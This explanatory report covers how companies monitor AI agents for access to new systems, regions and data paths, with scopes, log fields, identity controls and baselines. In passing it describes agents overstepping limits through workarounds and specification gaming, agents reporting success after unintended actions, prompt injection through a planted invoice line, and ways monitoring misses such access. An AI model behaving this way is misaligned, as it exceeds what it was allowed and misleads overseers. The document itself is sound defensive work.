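# Monitoring deployed AI agents for access to new systems, regions and sensitive data

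## What counts as new access, and why permissions do not settle it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. The tools are ordinary programs that might query a database, call an accounting application, write a file or send an email. To use them, the agent needs an account, much as an employee does. Its *agent identity* is the account or credential that other systems use to authorise and record its actions. Some agents have their own permissions, while others have *on-behalf-of access*, which means they use permissions delegated by a human user.

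A company that deploys agents can limit their access and also monitor the access they use. Monitoring for new access aims to detect when an agent starts using a system, region or data path it has not used before. Systems include applications, databases and ledgers (books of financial records, usually one per legal entity or accounting standard). "Region" can mean where a request comes from, where the data is stored or where the model processes it, and these may differ. A data path is the route data takes from a source, through the agent and its tools, to a destination. An agent can open a new data path within its usual systems and regions, for instance by emailing a table to an outside address instead of saving it in a shared folder as before.

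### The Singapore ledger

Suppose a company runs 200 finance agents. One of them matches supplier invoices against the ledgers of a German and an Irish subsidiary. It runs in one EU cloud region and writes a payment file at the end of each run. One day it reads the ledger of the Singapore subsidiary. Its credentials allow this because whoever set up the account gave it a finance role that covers every subsidiary, so the request succeeds without an error.

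That single read may be new in several ways. The ledger is new to the agent. If the Singapore books are stored on servers in Singapore, the storage region is new too, although the request still comes from the EU and the model still processes the data in the EU. If a Singapore supplier's bank details then appear in the payment file, sensitive data has also moved along a new path.

Official advice would make a company hesitate to use this agent at all, because writing payment files is hardly a low-risk, non-sensitive task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends agents only for tasks of that kind.

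### Permission, scope and history

Asking whether the agent was "allowed" to read the Singapore ledger combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the access was permitted, meaning that the access controls let this identity through. The second is whether it was within the *declared scope*, the written list of systems, ledgers, regions, data and actions that the agent's task requires. The third is whether it has happened before, judging by the *baseline*, a record or statistical model of the agent's normal activity. The invoice agent can produce most combinations of answers.

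| What the invoice agent does | Permitted? | In declared scope? | Done before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the German ledger on its nightly run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a second Irish ledger, which its owner added to the scope last week | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the Singapore ledger for the first time | Yes | No | No |
| Reads the Singapore ledger nightly, as it has since a faulty set-up in March | Yes | No | Yes |
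| Tries the Irish ledger after its permission has lapsed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries the payroll system and meets a refusal | No | No | No |

The second and fourth rows cause the trouble in practice. A detector that looks only for first-time access will raise an alert about the second Irish ledger, where nothing is wrong, and will miss the nightly Singapore reads, which became part of the baseline in March. Comparing access with the declared scope classifies both rows correctly, provided that somebody keeps the scope up to date. If the scope is vague or nobody has written one, access can only be compared with the agent's history.

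*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) draws the lines a little differently. It separates identity (is this the agent it claims to be?), authorisation (is the action permitted?) and what Dasher calls behavioural intent (is the agent doing what the company deployed it to do?). Dasher is vice president of marketing at Cequence Security, which sells controls for agents, but the distinction is sound. It does leave out the agent's history, which commercial detectors often use as a stand-in for intent. Microsoft, for example, flags "unfamiliar resource access" when an agent targets resources that it does not usually access, and explains that this can mean an attacker is reaching beyond the agent's intended purpose. That is possible, but the same alert can also result from the case in the second row of the table.

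The company should take the Singapore permission away. The six agencies recommend least privilege, which means limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum that its task requires, but that minimum is hard to know in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek public comment on the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. An administrator who doesn't know the minimum will tend to grant too much, because people complain when an agent stops halfway through the month-end close but not when it has a permission it doesn't need.

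The problem is worse when an agent acts on a person's behalf. If the invoice agent works for the group's financial controller, it may inherit the controller's access to every subsidiary, which fits the controller's job rather than the agent's task. Permission checks can also go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if a system checks entitlements once at start-up instead of at every call, an attacker can exploit an old decision to allow access.

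Agents would still need monitoring even if their permissions were exact. An agent permitted to open the German ledger to check one invoice can usually read the rest of it. Dasher describes a customer-support agent with legitimate permission to retrieve records and initiate refunds, which it could use to download thousands of records or issue hundreds of refunds.

### Five causes of the same log entry

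Return to the day of the Singapore read. At least five different things could have happened.

The task may have changed, for example if someone in the finance team asked the agent to take on Singapore's invoices and forgot to update the declared scope. Or the agent may be misconfigured because an administrator copied another agent's settings, including its list of ledgers.

The model may also have chosen a workaround. Perhaps an invoice named a supplier that was missing from the Irish ledger, so the model searched elsewhere and found a match in Singapore. The six agencies call this kind of shortcut *specification gaming*. Their example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* appeared after news that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national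 healthcare database during research. In it, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber attributes such behaviour to a system that optimises for finishing the task and does not reliably understand the limits an employee would take for granted.

A fourth possibility is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. One of the day's invoices may have contained a line telling its reader to look up certain bank details in Singapore, and the model followed it. Last, someone may have stolen the agent's credentials and used them to read the ledger, without the agent doing anything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that keys and tokens are easier to steal when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

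In each of these cases, the monitor receives much the same record, showing that an identity read a ledger at a particular time and that the system allowed it. The cause lies outside that record, in a conversation between colleagues, a settings file, the model's intermediate reasoning, the text of an invoice, or a theft from another machine. More detailed logging recovers part of the cause, but the agencies caution that the architecture of agent systems "can obscure what caused a particular action". Agents may start sub-agents and delegate work through long chains that operators do not always see. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different runs, so an investigator who replays the invoice run may not see the Singapore read again.

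The agencies' guidance includes a hypothetical scenario that is similar to the invoice agent's and requires no unusual system. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

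Asking the agent what it was doing does not solve the problem, because its answer is also model output. According to Cragg, agents sometimes report that a task went fine after taking an action that nobody intended. So a monitor can support the claim that this identity has not read this ledger before, but very little beyond that. Determining whether the read was an oversight or an intrusion takes other evidence.

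### What carries over from monitoring people

Long before AI agents arrived, security teams had to deal with employees who misused legitimate access and intruders who logged in with real passwords. They responded with *user and entity behaviour analytics* (UEBA), which compares the behaviour of accounts and machines with their own past and with that of their peers. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion article by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, describes a person's baseline as covering the systems they use, their login patterns, their use of data and their administrative actions. Hunt, the chief product officer of Securonix, another vendor in this market, stresses that signals matter more in combination, so an unfamiliar system together with a larger volume of sensitive data deserves more attention than either alone.

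For the Singapore read, UEBA adds context that the permission and the log entry lack. It might show that the agent had never accessed an Asian ledger in eight months of work, and that no other invoice agent had either. Or it might show that a dozen of its peers began reading the Singapore ledger in the same week, which would suggest a reorganisation rather than an intruder, although a bad configuration file pushed to a dozen agents would look the same.

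Many of the signals that work for monitoring people do not work for agents. A payroll clerk's sign-in at three in the morning is unusual in itself, but an agent may run around the clock. Speed used to reveal a script behind a human account, because no person opens dozens of services within seconds. According to the Exabeam article, an agent may do this in one ordinary workflow. High volume is unremarkable for the same reason.

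Microsoft's list of detections for agents, in a version from May 2026, also omits "impossible travel" (two sign-ins too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time) and "password spray" (an attacker trying common passwords on many accounts). Expel, a security firm, lists both among the detections it takes from Microsoft's identity-protection service for human users. Microsoft's agent identities don't use passwords in any case. The list for agents has unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach unauthorised resources, and sign-ins on behalf of a user whom the service has already flagged as risky.

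Old signals such as a spike in requests no longer have fixed thresholds, but they keep some value when compared with an individual agent's usual behavior. Ten thousand requests an hour may be normal for one agent and alarming for another. The same applies to working hours. The Exabeam article says activity at 3 am is not inherently suspicious, while Hunt still counts unusual operating times as a sign of trouble. Both vendors can be right if "unusual" is judged against the agent's own history. If the invoice agent has run at two every morning since its deployment, a run at noon departs from its pattern, whatever the office hours are.

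This monitoring depends on records that distinguish agents from people. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, partly because its risk detections work less well when an agent signs in through an account designed for human behavior.

The resources an agent touches are then the more informative signal, but much depends on how finely the monitor records them. The Exabeam article gives the example of a finance agent that normally uses accounting systems but not software-development or HR platforms. By that test, the Singapore read is normal because it was in an accounting system, quite possibly the same application that holds the German and Irish books. A monitor that records applications but not individual ledgers would not flag it.

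There is also reason to expect more such events from agents than from people with the same permissions. Hunt argues that agents explore the limits of their access rights much faster than any person, and without a sense of what is appropriate. An employee may hold a stray permission for years without learning of it. The argument is plausible but not based on measurements. Exabeam and Securonix both sell behavioural analytics, and neither company's article reports detection rates on agents.

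### How common out-of-scope actions are

In August 2026, the IT research firm Enterprise Management Associates published a survey sponsored by Cequence Security. TechInformed reports that it covered 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Of these respondents, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. They included 29.2% who reported measurable harm, such as data exposure or financial loss, and 35.6% who caught a near miss, both as shares of all respondents.

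Both figures are shares of all 202 respondents, and they add up to the 65%. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) present the 29% as a share of only the affected companies, which would put measurable harm at about 19% of the sample. That looks like a mistake, since just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action.

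The 65% is self-reported, and nobody checked the incidents. It could be too low, because 47% of respondents lacked an automated central inventory of their agents and 46% could not easily produce a full record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days, so those who knew of no incidents may have missed some. It could also be too high, because a respondent without a written scope has to judge from memory what the company intended. The survey's wording combines permission and scope, so we cannot tell how many cases resembled the Singapore read and how many were attempts at forbidden access. EMA also did not break down the reported harm by type or severity.

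The 65% is also a share of organisations, not of agents. SecureWorld reports that over 43% of the organisations ran between six and 20 agents and nearly 40% ran more. If every organisation had 20 agents, and each agent independently had a 5% chance of ever straying from its task, about 64% of organisations would have a case to report. So the figure is compatible with agents that mostly keep to their tasks. It is also weak evidence about finance, because the leading uses in SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* are IT help desks, software development, security operations and customer support.

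The answers about permissions are probably more dependable, because they concern how a company sets up its agents rather than what it noticed. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% granted access by least privilege. Another 38.1% gave broad standing access with periodic reviews, and nearly 11% gave an agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it. Only 34.2% checked authorisation when an agent attempted an action. Even that check would have let the invoice agent into the Singapore ledger, unless someone had already written a rule for its task.

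## Declaring the agent's scope and recording what it does

To write a rule for an agent's task, a company must know that the agent exists and be able to find someone who knows what it is for. It therefore needs an inventory that lists every agent's owner, account, permissions, model version and workflow. A commentary in SC Media recommends recording much the same information, plus the name of whoever can stop the agent or reverse its actions.

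### Inventory, owner and identity

Each agent also needs an account that nothing else uses. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, now generally available, provides such accounts within Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities and sign-ins. A developer creates a *blueprint*, a template for a kind of agent, and then uses it to create an agent identity for each running agent. In Microsoft's admin centre, an administrator can see any agent identity's description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs.

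Microsoft Entra requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor. If the sponsor leaves or changes jobs, an automated workflow can transfer the role to someone else. Entra's "owners" are optional and look after technical configuration. The owner listed in an inventory should be more like Entra's sponsor. For the invoice agent, this should be someone in accounts payable who can say whether Singapore's invoices are part of the agent's job, which the engineer who set up the account probably can't.

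Agents with separate identities may still share credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can take over every agent identity created from it. If the company built its 200 finance agents from one blueprint, an intruder with that ability could read the Singapore ledger as any of them, and the log would show a genuine agent's identity each time. When an outside vendor publishes the blueprint, the vendor also manages its credentials, and the customer cannot see or replace them. The inventory should therefore record each agent's blueprint and who publishes it.

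### A scope that software can check

The SC Media commentary wants a written scope to cover the task, permitted methods, prohibited outcomes, restricted systems and organisational boundaries. A person can apply a document like that, but monitoring software needs exact values to compare with a log entry. The invoice agent's scope might look like this:

```yaml
agent: invoice-matcher-07
scope_version: 4
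approved_by: head of accounts payable
expires: 2026-12-31
purpose: match supplier invoices and prepare the nightly payment file
acts_for_user: none
may_call_agents: none
schedule: daily, 02:00-04:00 UTC
access:
  - system: accounting
    ledgers: [DE-01, IE-01, IE-02]
    actions: [read]
    max_records_per_run: 5000
  - system: invoice-inbox
    actions: [read]
  - system: payments-folder
    actions: [create_file]
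regions:
  request_from: [eu-west]
  data_stored_in: [eu-west, eu-central]
  model_runs_in: [eu-west]
sensitive_data:
  - class: supplier_bank_details
    from: [accounting, invoice-inbox]
    to: [model, payments-folder]
anything_else: out_of_scope
```

The last line means nobody has to foresee that the agent might try Singapore. The names also matter, because software can compare `IE-02` with an entry in the accounting application's log if both use the same code, but a person would have to interpret "our European books".

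Version 4 of the scope replaced version 3 last week and added the second Irish ledger, IE-02. A read of that ledger two weeks ago was out of scope, and the monitor needs version 3 to classify it correctly. In March, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, posted a draft that leaves the format of such a policy open but calls for numbered versions that people can review.

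Software cannot check the `purpose` line. If the agent reads 4,000 supplier records to match one invoice, it stays within every limit in the file, because the record limit would catch only larger excesses.

The company can also copy the scope into the agent's prompt, but there it is only an instruction. The SC Media commentary distinguishes telling an agent to stay off the internet from running it on a network without internet access. For the invoice agent, access controls should enforce the scope in the file, and the monitor should compare the agent's activity with that scope. The agent's account should not have permission to edit the file.

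### The fields of a usable access record

Suppose the invoice agent reads the Singapore ledger during its run on 6 October. A complete record of that read would contain these fields:

| Field | Value for this read | What it helps to detect or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | invoice-matcher-07 | Any departure from this agent's history |
| Model and prompt version | Model build 3, prompt 12 | A change in behaviour after an update |
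| Task | Nightly matching, run 412 | Activity outside the declared scope; links between steps |
| User represented | None | Use of a person's permissions |
| Tool | Supplier lookup | An unfamiliar tool, or a faulty one |
| System | Accounting application | A new system |
| Ledger | SG-01 | A new ledger |
| Action | Read | A first write to a ledger it has only read |
| Result | Allowed, one record | Refused attempts and unusual volume |
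| Request region | eu-west | Credentials in use from a new place |
| Storage region | Singapore | Data from a new place |
| Processing region | eu-west | A model running in a new place |
| Data class | Supplier bank details | Sensitive data on the move |
| Destination | Model input | A new data path |
| Time | 02:14 UTC | Unusual hours and the order of events |

The monitor can detect access to a new system from the agent, system and time fields alone. To detect access to a new ledger, it also needs the ledger field. To detect a new data path, it usually needs two records linked by the run number, because the bank details leave the Singapore ledger in one step and reach the payment file in another.

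*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a shorter minimum list. It covers the agent, the user or system it represents, the resource or tool, the requested action, the decision on it, the time and an identifier that links related requests. It also includes any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. With those fields a company could notice a new system, and a new ledger if it treats each ledger as a resource, but it could not reliably notice a new region or follow the bank details to their destination. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, so the fields may change.

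*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, records the action that the model proposed separately from the command that the tool ran. Comparing the two could settle who or what was at fault for the Singapore read. If the model proposed looking up one Irish supplier and the tool then searched every subsidiary's books, the fault lies in the tool. The design also stores a *hash* of the agent program and its tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it would reveal that someone had changed the lookup tool the day before.

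The log should also include blocked actions. If access controls block the agent from the payroll system, no data moves, but the attempt is new and may be the first sign of a planted instruction. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues for explaining blocked actions, and reports that checking each action before it runs adds only single-digit milliseconds and produces a record as a by-product.

Logging the full contents of each call would create a second copy of the suppliers' bank details. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of a call's parameters and outputs instead. An investigator can then confirm that a known file passed through, but cannot search the hashes for account numbers, so software has to assign the data class before it discards the content. Plain hashes also protect account numbers poorly, because an attacker can hash every plausible number and look for a match.

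There is less agreement on how much of the model's reasoning to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* omits the model's thought process. The monitor can detect access to a new ledger without a reasoning trace. A trace might help an investigator tell a workaround from a prompt injection, but it may be a poor account of why the model acted, as the agent's own answers may be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends linking each piece of information to the actions that depended on it, and warns that recording and querying these links takes more resources than any other part of the log.

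### Where to collect the records

No single log is likely to contain every field. The identity provider, such as Entra, checks credentials and issues access tokens. A tool gateway is a program that the agent's tool calls pass through. The endpoint is the computer the agent runs on.

| Collection point | What it can record of the Singapore read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | A sign-in to the accounting application | The ledger, the data and later actions inside the application |
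| Tool gateway | The task, tool and arguments, and whether policy allowed the call | Calls that bypass the gateway; further steps inside the tool |
| Application audit log | The ledger and the action, if the application logs reads | The prompt and model; often the agent behind a user's name |
| Database log | The query and tables, if the database logs reads | The agent, if the application uses one shared database account |
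| Network exit | The destination address, time and volume of outgoing traffic | The ledger, encrypted contents and traffic that stays inside |
| Endpoint | The process, its connections and local files | Agents on other machines; events inside the remote application |

The invoice agent signs in to the accounting application every night, so a sign-in log won't show whether it opened Singapore's books on a particular night. Finding the sign-ins also takes some care, because Entra has four types of sign-in log, two for users and two for software identities. Microsoft warns that agents may appear in any of them, depending on whose permissions they use.

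Entra's audit logs, which record changes such as the creation of an account, are harder to interpret. That page describes an `agentType` field that marks agents, but a Microsoft FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default and that administrators should look up each object. The FAQ may predate the field. An administrator can check by creating a test agent and seeing whether the log marks it as one. The FAQ also says that logs of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, list agents as ordinary applications or users.

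Network logs have a different weakness. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, points out that a network monitor cannot identify which process opened a connection. It therefore cannot distinguish an approved application from an unapproved script when both call the same model provider.

For the invoice agent, the most useful pair of logs is the tool gateway's, which records the agent's task, and the accounting application's audit log, which records access to the ledger. The company can also compare the two. If the application logs a read under the agent's identity and the gateway has no matching call, someone may be using stolen credentials, or the agent may have found another route. This check works only if both logs use a common identifier. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz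 (2026) propose one that travels with each request from user to agent to service, so that each participant can record its own part. They designed it for reconstructing events afterwards, not for live enforcement.

### Shared accounts, borrowed permissions and chains

McGuinness (2026) describes agent platforms that register one client identifier and run many agents under it, so the applications they call can identify only the platform. If the 200 finance agents shared an account in this way, the first agent to read the Singapore ledger would trigger an alert for first-time access, but the other 199 could then read it without triggering another, because the account would already have read it.

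With on-behalf-of access, systems often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). If the financial controller opens the Singapore ledger every Monday, the log entry will look routine even when an agent using her permissions is opening it for the first time.

The remedy is an access token, the signed credential sent with a request, that has separate fields for the person and the agent. The IETF draft puts the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in `sub`. On a platform like those McGuinness describes, however, `client_id` would identify the platform. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes another field, `act`, for the party acting with delegated authority. The accounting application must then copy both names into its log, or its record of which ledger was accessed won't distinguish the agent from the person.

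Chains of agents cause a subtler error. Suppose the company later lets the invoice agent consult a supplier-lookup agent that serves the whole group and reads every ledger daily. The lookup agent's read of Singapore's books is within its scope and matches its history, but the invoice agent's request for it is new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record that names the calling and called agents, identifies the whole workflow, and points back to the step that made the request. The monitor can use such records to trace the read to the invoice agent and check it against that agent's scope.

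*Agent Flight Recorder* also records the authority that one agent passed to another, and recommends a signed delegation token when the two belong to different organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the task of keeping these records consistent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

### Protecting and keeping the logs

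An agent that can edit its own log, or an attacker who controls the agent, can delete the record of the Singapore read. The gateway and the accounting application should therefore write the records, and the agent's account should have no access to where they are stored. An agent's own log can still help with debugging, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that it cannot prove to a third party what the agent did, so they keep the audit store separate.

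*Tamper-evident* logs make later changes detectable. A common method is a hash chain. If $r_n$ is the $n$th record and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, the log stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n).$$

Changing record 40 changes its hash, which changes the hash of record 41 and every one after it. Someone who controls the entire log could recompute all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system with different administrators. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining append-only storage and hash chains with this kind of outside copy. A hash chain cannot reveal a record that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged, so the comparison between the gateway and the application is still necessary.

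The company must also keep the logs long enough to investigate problems that are discovered late. Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025). If an investigator discovers in October that a faulty set-up has let the agent into Singapore's books since March, the March sign-ins will be gone unless the company exported them.

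Legal retention periods depend on the country, the industry and the kind of record, so a company with books in Germany, Ireland and Singapore has to establish the periods for each country. The IETF draft specifies no retention period and refers to the deployer's security policy. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as rules that require companies to attribute, authorise and audit transactions. A sensible starting point is to keep the access records as long as the payment records they explain, subject to privacy law.

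Privacy law can limit how much is recorded about an agent. When an agent works for a named employee, its access records are also records about that employee. Canale and Soulis note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what its purpose requires, and that even hourly notes of which AI tool is active add up to a timeline of someone's work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests matching retention and access to each reader's role. For example, an auditor might need the agent's credentials and policy versions, while a supplier would see only the action that concerned it.

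### Agents missing from the inventory

This record-keeping depends on the company knowing that the agent exists. If the financial controller writes a short script that calls a language model and runs commands on her laptop, the script acts with her privileges, and the accounting application may attribute its reads to her. Canale and Soulis built a detector for such unapproved agents on Windows computers.

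They sort agents into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside other editors, local model runtimes, AI browsers, agent frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting infrastructure such as tool servers. They then look for evidence in six layers: the software's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration and history. A commercial coding agent on the first author's computer left traces in all six layers, while a home-made Python agent left two traces, a connection to a model provider and a command shell.

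An ordinary script can leave the same pattern. Canale and Soulis call two programs *behavioural twins* if they behave identically but differ in their own identity or in the service they contact. In their notation, $\beta(p)$ stands for a program's behaviour, such as its processes and the timing of its connections, and $\iota(p)$ for those identities. For twins $a$ and $b$,

$$\beta(a)=\beta(b), \qquad \iota(a)\neq\iota(b).$$

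If an agent $a$ and a harmless script $b$ behave identically, any detector $f$ that depends only on behaviour must give $f(a)=f(b)$, so it either misses the agent or flags the script.

Agent Detector detects home-made agents mainly by looking for a process that both contacts a known model service and runs a shell. It identifies tools and services using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. The program doesn't read prompts or file contents, and it doesn't block anything, but it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

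The researchers tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, each repeated five times. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts against services such as a software package index. In the table, a program counts as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that were flagged.

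| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Script interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Any process with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
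| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. This supports the argument about simple rules, although Canale and Soulis acknowledge that finer timing features might separate real agents from real scripts.

Agent Detector's perfect score is much less reliable. The researchers corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of these same cases, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Two of the 12 agents were caught in only three of five runs. The program caught 11 of the 12 when it ran with administrator rights, which is closer to the intended deployment. The synthetic agents used invalid keys, so no language model answered them, and the test measured only the traces an agent leaves, not its decisions.

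Timing matters more in practice because the program is meant to scan once an hour. The researchers scanned for an agent with intermittent connections 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times. To identify connections to providers that share network addresses with other services, the program relies on Windows' temporary record of recently resolved names. After 295 seconds, it could no longer identify any of those connections. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. Continuous logging of processes and name lookups should catch more short-lived agents, but Canale and Soulis did not test it.

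## Building a baseline of normal access

Gaps in the inventory also make it harder to establish what each agent normally does. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the vendor Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle to define normal behaviour because they don't fully know which agents they run. She thinks an agent's owner should set the baseline for its normal behaviour.

Titus was commenting on her employer's survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. In the results, which Abnormal AI (2026) published in November, 46% of respondents rated themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that about two in five gave their organisations one of the top two ratings. That leaves only about one in seven in between,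 which is an odd distribution for a question about skill.

A possible explanation is that many respondents had no baseline for agents to rate. Only about half said they maintained one, compared with 76.2% for users' sign-ins. If the 46% come mostly from the other half, the figure measures how many companies have no baseline for agents and is weak evidence of how hard one is to build. In *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, Geller (2026) describes the same respondents as "unable" to establish safe baselines, a stronger claim than the answer they chose.

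Other answers are hard to reconcile. Some 87% called baselining mostly or comprehensively operational in their organisations, and about 72% felt better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, although fewer of them kept baselines for software than for people. All these figures are self-ratings, and the survey's sponsor sells a product meant to address the problem. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) describes an Abnormal AI product, announced in July, that builds a baseline for each AI tool and agent.

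### Whose history to compare

The most obvious approach is to build a baseline for each agent. If an invoice agent has never read the Singapore ledger, its first read stands out. A company-wide baseline would miss that read because accountants in Singapore open the ledger all day. But a company-wide baseline works better when something is new to everyone. If all 200 finance agents start saving files to a new archive, it produces one alert instead of one for each agent.

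An agent with several tasks may need a baseline for each. Suppose the invoice agent also read the payroll accounts to estimate unpaid wages at month-end. In a merged history, payroll reads would look normal even on nights when the agent was only matching invoices. The monitor can also keep separate histories for each version of the model and prompt, but every split leaves less history in each part. An agent that makes 12,000 accesses in a month, spread over two tasks and three prompt versions, averages only 2,000 for each combination. Alternatively, the monitor can pool the histories of a peer group, meaning agents with similar tasks.

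On-behalf-of access needs a baseline for each pair of user and agent, because their separate histories can miss access that is new for the pair. For example, a financial controller and an expenses agent may both use the Singapore ledger regularly, so neither history would show that the agent had never opened it for her. The user's history can also cause false alarms because, as Pogorelec points out, an agent may need a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly.

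Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper on the vendor's own product, chooses whose activity to baseline according to the type of agent. For a chatbot outside the company's systems, Exabeam profiles the user. For an agent that works through several service accounts and keys, it tries to combine the activity from all of them into one history. For a "digital worker" with its own account, it applies the same analytics as for an employee. Exabeam recommends setting up agents as formal user identities wherever possible so that existing models work unmodified. This conflicts with Microsoft's advice against giving agents ordinary user accounts.

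Salesforce has described a system for monitoring Agentforce, the platform on which its customers build agents. The system scores each session against the history of the user, the agent and the customer organisation, then combines the scores. Two of the company's data scientists, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), presented it in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* at the security conference [un]prompted in March 2026. They reported that it reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading customers' prompts. According to an online summary of the talk's transcript, the system covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 agents active each day.

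Combining user, agent and organisation baselines can help because each level may account for activity that looks unusual at another. A user who has never accessed a table may be working with an agent that reads it hourly. An agent's burst of activity may coincide with a busy day across the customer's organisation. Rittinghouse told the audience that profiling an agent within its organisation produced far fewer false alarms than profiling users alone.

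The figure of 30 alerts is harder to interpret, because any system can reduce its alerts by raising its thresholds, and the figure doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. A company with its own 200 agents has only one organisation to profile, so a subsidiary or department would have to serve as the third level. If the rule for combining levels required unusual behaviour at every level, it would ignore the Singapore read, which is new for the agent but ordinary for the company.

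### Whether agents are more predictable than people

Rittinghouse attributed the lower number of false alarms to an agent's logic being more constrained than a person's behaviour. Exabeam takes nearly the opposite view, that two runs of the same workflow "may produce completely different sequences of actions". Neither company has published measurements comparing agents with people.

There are measurements of how much agents vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, and ran each model ten times on each task. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan compared the order in which the agent called its tools:

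$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

The edit distance is the number of tool calls to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. If two runs each make four calls and differ in one, their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity over all models and tasks was 0.87. On a typical task, ten runs produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences, depending on the model.

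The arguments, which are the values the agent passed to each tool, were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.69. The name of a ledger is usually an argument, so this variation can include changes in which ledger the agent accesses. Suppose an agent calls the same lookup tool in two runs, each time passing a ledger, a supplier and a record limit. If it passes "Kelly Ltd" in one run and "Kelly Limited" in the other, two of the four distinct values match and the overlap is 0.5. If it passes the same supplier in both runs but switches to the Singapore ledger in one, the overlap is also 0.5. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict whether the agent completed its task, and calls it benign, but a change of ledger is not benign for access monitoring.

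Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. The overlap of arguments was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks. An agent that matches invoices by a fixed procedure should therefore be easier to baseline than a general assistant, and both vendors may be right about the agents they have in mind.

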